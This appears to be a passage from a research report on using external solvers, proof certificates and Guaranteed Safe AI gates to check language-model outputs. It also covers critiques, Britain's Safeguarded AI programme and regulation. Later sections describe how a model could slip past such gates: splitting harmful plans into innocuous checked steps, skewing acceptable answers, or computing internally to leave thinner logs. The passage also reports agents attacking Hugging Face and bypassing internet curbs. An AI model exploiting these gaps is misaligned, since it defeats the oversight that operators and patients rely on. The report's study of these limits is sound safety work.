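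All of this relies on software outside the network, such as an SMT solver, Lean or a program that calculates with exact fractions. A developer who moves a solver's work into a network would still need an external solver or checker to prove that the network does it correctly.

#### The distance to frontier models

Qwen 3 32B has about 250 times as many weights as GPT-2 small, and the largest models have many more. The difference in scope is even greater, since Somani's proof covers 1,280 prompts and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token prompts. The proof also concerns a choice between two tokens, for which a reference program gives the right answer. Most of what frontier models do has no such reference program.

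Ordinary software is much closer to this standard, since the proofs that exist for some SAT proof checkers cover every formula.

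## What separate solvers contribute to safety and what they leave open

A proof that a checker handles every formula correctly matters for safety only if something depends on the checker's verdict. Advocates of keeping exact software outside the network make three safety claims for it. It keeps the trusted base small, so few components have to be correct for the system's actions to be safe. It leaves a visible record of the computation, and it can act as a gate that lets a model's proposal take effect only after a checker accepts it. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a system with a thorough log but no gate can still carry out an unsafe proposal, and investigators have little to work with if a gate keeps no log.

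### A drug dose at the gate

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read patients' records and propose doses of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The label of this invented drug ties the highest daily dose to creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys clean the blood:

| Clearance (mL per minute) | Highest daily dose |
|---|---|
| 60 or more | 800 mg |
| 30 to just under 60 | 400 mg |
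| Under 30 | 200 mg |

Doctors often estimate clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula. For a woman it is

0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine),

with weight in kilograms and the creatinine level of the blood in milligrams per decilitre. An 80-year-old patient who weighs 56 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.8 has a clearance of 2,856 / 129.6, or about 22.

The model proposes 400 mg a day. A short checker computes the clearance, looks up the limit of 200 mg and rejects the proposal. The pharmacy accepts orders only from the checker, so the dose never reaches the patient. The checker rejects the dose whether the model made an arithmetic error, misread the label or followed malicious instructions hidden in a document. A solver would have more to do if the patient took ten interacting drugs and needed a timetable that kept them apart, but a checker could still examine the finished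 timetable.

The patient's safety still depends on several things:

- The checker's code is correct, and so is the computer that runs it.
- Someone entered the current limits from the label.
- The patient's age, weight and creatinine level are right.
- A maximum daily dose is an adequate definition of "safe" for this patient.
- Nobody can order the drug without going through the checker.

The model, with its billions of weights, is not on the list, which is a gain. But the other items can fail even when the computation is correct. If the record still shows the patient's old weight of 80 kg, her clearance comes out at 31.5 and the checker accepts 400 mg, twice what she should get. It would also accept a dose of zero, because the rule sets no minimum. The trusted base for the machine-checked part of a system can be very small. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues,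 2024) notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof. It also reports that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The record shows the inputs, the formula and the rejection, so a pharmacist can later repeat the calculation and spot the old weight. Repeated rejections for the same drug would also suggest that something is wrong with the model. But the record starts when the model submits a dose, so it does not show why the model chose 400 mg.

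In some jobs, rejecting an answer at the gate may leave no safe default. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers*, an essay on certificates and machine learning, makes this point with the example of an aircraft in tricky weather, which needs a constant supply of good decisions. A patient with a serious infection can't wait indefinitely for an acceptable dose either, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as a doctor on call. That fallback belongs in the trusted base too.

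### Certificates around a language model

Most of what a language model produces is prose, which is harder to check than a number such as a dose. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) leaves the model itself unverified and attaches Lean certificates to the computations around it, wherever its output becomes structured data.

One certificate covers answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. A second call to a model splits the answer into separate claims, and a classifier judges whether each document supports or contradicts each claim. Suppose a treatment recommendation contains 20 equally weighted claims. The documents support 19 of them, but the drug's label contradicts the other, which is that a clearance of 22 is within the permitted range. A system that reports only support would score the answer at 95%. Koomullil's gate adds up the weight of the contradicted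 claims separately and blocks the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. Here that weight is 5%, so a threshold of 2% would block the answer and one of 10% would let it through. The proof guarantees that the gate applies the threshold, but a person has to choose it.

An auditor runs Lean's kernel on the certificate and lists every axiom it depends on. The auditor rejects the certificate if the list contains anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms and the assumptions the certificate declares by name. The auditor also checks that the response the user received matches the one in the certificate. None of these checks requires the model's weights or prompt.

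Koomullil sorts the declared assumptions by how an auditor might eventually remove them. Some are mathematical theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean in the right form, and others are standard assumptions about cryptography. Five depend on judgements by a model or a person, and no proof can replace them:

- Two wordings that the system treats as equivalent really mean the same.
- The classifier is right about which documents support or contradict a claim.
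- The list of claims covers the whole answer.
- The stated confidence in each reasoning step is no higher than the true chance that the step is right.
- Repeated samples from the model are independent.

He wants whoever deploys the system to keep test results for each of the five and to repeat the tests on a schedule, such as monthly for the classifier. The tests would measure the handover errors that solvers cannot catch, but they would not prevent them.

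In an experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several documents, the gate caught every contradiction Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of the sound answers to catch every contradiction. Koomullil revised the experiment's hypotheses between versions, so the results need independent replication.

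A second experiment tested a gate on an agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated set of files. Before and after each action, Lean checked conditions that people had written. The gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. That was well short of Koomullil's target of 95%. Although the certificates for these actions rest on no axioms, a third of the unsafe actions got through because the written conditions did not cover them. The log showed which conditions were missing, which is good evidence that keeping a record is useful.

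Another part of the system can salvage a blocked answer by keeping the largest set of claims that meets the rules and dropping the rest. This could be dangerous in medicine. If the system kept "give 400 mg a day" and dropped "unless clearance is under 30", every remaining claim might have support, but the advice would be wrong for patients with clearance under 30. The rules would have to tie such claims together. Koomullil proposes that a report, called an assurance card, accompany each response. The card also exists only as a specification so far, and the two examples in the paper use invented numbers.

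### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues extend the idea of a gate to AI systems in general. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must show, with a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system or a particular output meets the specification according to the world model. In the hospital example, the clearance formula and the label serve as a very small world model.

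The framework does not require anyone to understand the AI system. It grades each of its three parts by how much safety that part would provide. World models, for instance, range from none at all, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models with a proof that they follow from physical laws. Under the framework, testing alone, however thorough, does not earn a high enough verifier grade for a strong guarantee.

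They accept that a world model can be wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A proof about a long plan therefore guarantees little unless the world model is very accurate. The same formula applies to a network's errors in a long calculation. They recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model has failed. A self-driving car can't switch off in traffic, so it also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

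They also see a benefit in letting outsiders examine and challenge the specification and assumptions, and in letting parties that distrust one another run the same check on a certificate. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing.

They also concede that specifications are hard to write. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. Enforcing a rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Measurable substitutes tend to fail once a system optimises for them. For example, a hospital system required to keep reported side effects low could do so by favouring patients who rarely complain.

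### The criticisms

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the framework's co-authors, identifies an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive objections.

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. The tool did not guarantee a successful landing or rule out a defective transistor. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it.

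Dickson's harder example is DNA. He argues that a system would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on his essay objects that the framework suggests narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That reply is fair for such guarantees, because a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. But the framework's examples also include a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

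Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, replies to Dickson that the framework does not promise a zero failure rate, since a specification can refer to probabilities of harm. This corrects Dickson's description, but those probabilities still have to come from a world model, and any bound on them is wrong if the model is wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather list the likely threats and ask directly whether each one could happen. He also considers even small language models far too large to verify, and raises the same rounding problem that limited Somani's proof.

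Psychology may be even harder to specify than biology. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. There is no limit for such exploitation comparable to the one on a drug label.

These objections are strong against guarantees about open-ended harm but much weaker against guarantees of narrow rules, such as a maximum dose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a compatible view. It calls formal verification a 100% guarantee given the stated assumptions, but says current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

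### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has been trying to put the framework into practice since 2024, at first under Dalrymple's direction. It originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified gatekeepers.

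ARIA has changed the plan a great deal. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million competition for machine-learning research. Dalrymple's reason, quoted in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general models would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

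In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. As the programme's new director, she has moved its focus to cybersecurity and to tools that let AI agents write proofs. By December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million of the £59 million budget to eight security projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

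Software is better suited to proofs than medicine or energy, because a program's permitted behaviour is much easier to state. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by friendly hackers on real systems, including a helicopter. But ARIA doesn't rely on proofs alone, even for software. A funding call that opened in September, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, requires applicants to state their assumptions and has a separate team attack every verified system.

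Ammann expects that as automated proof grows, trust will be concentrated in specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Part of the programme therefore works on ways to show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. She lists as an open question how much the benefit of using AI agents depends on their reliability and on how well their goals match their users' goals.

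### Why the model asked, and what it does next

Checking a solver's answer can confirm that it fits the question, but not what the model is using it for. If a solver finds an input that crashes a program, the certificate is the same whether a developer wants to fix the fault or an attacker wants to exploit it. A model could also split a harmful plan into many innocent-looking calculations that would each pass their checks.

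The check also does not cover what happens to the result. A model might receive a correct timetable and then ignore it or send it to the wrong person. Hatfield-Dodds makes the related point that a tool can easily be turned into an agent. Someone can ask the tool for the best next action as robot commands, and a simple loop will carry them out.

The gate also leaves the model free to choose among acceptable answers. For the patient with a limit of 200 mg, the model could propose 200 mg, 50 mg or no dose. If it always proposed 50 mg for one group of patients, no single proposal would break the rule. Checking one dose at a time cannot reveal this pattern, but someone could find it by comparing many proposals in the log.

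### Fewer calls to log

Investigators may see less when a model does a solver's work internally. If a model plans an attack on an electricity grid with an external solver, its requests may include a description of the grid's lines and loads. If it can do the same calculation in its activations, the log may contain only the final commands. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the calculation either, since it does not reliably show how the model reached an answer. A company that wants this record might prefer to keep long calculations in an external solver even if the model could do them perfectly. But the log covers only what the model sends to the solver, so the company cannot count on seeing everything.

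Tool access is itself a risk. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, probably by a swarm of OpenAI's own agents. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that after another incident in September, OpenAI paused its other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models.

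This counts in favour of absorption, because a program that runs inside a neural network can produce only tokens and cannot open a connection by itself. It counts less against solvers than against tools in general, because a SAT solver needs only the formula and can run on a machine with no internet access or sensitive files. A general code interpreter can do much more, so it needs much stronger containment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using formal verification for the containment itself, for example to prove that an agent can operate only within approved systems. Such a proof does not require a general definition of harm.

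### What the rules require

The main technical requirements of the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks, and must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical target. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it, and must include signed and dated test reports in the technical documentation.

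These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as AI that serves as a safety component of an electricity grid, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The second group would probably include the dosing system, as a medical device.

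The EU AI Act does not favour external solvers. It requires a record of events, not of every calculation, so a network that works out a dose internally can comply. A log of solver calls makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but if an outside company supplies the solver for a high-risk system, the provider needs a written agreement covering the information and technical help that company will give. Free and open-source tools are generally exempt from this requirement. A solver that only follows rules written by people probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, but it becomes part of a regulated system once a high-risk one relies on it.

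Older safety standards come closer to a preference. IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, has four levels. It highly recommends formal proof at the strictest level, and at every level above the lowest it advises against using AI to correct faults. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires engineers to show that a development or testing tool is dependable if it replaces a required step and they don't verify its output by an approved method. This rule favours a separate checker, but it leaves open whether the answer comes from a solver or a network.
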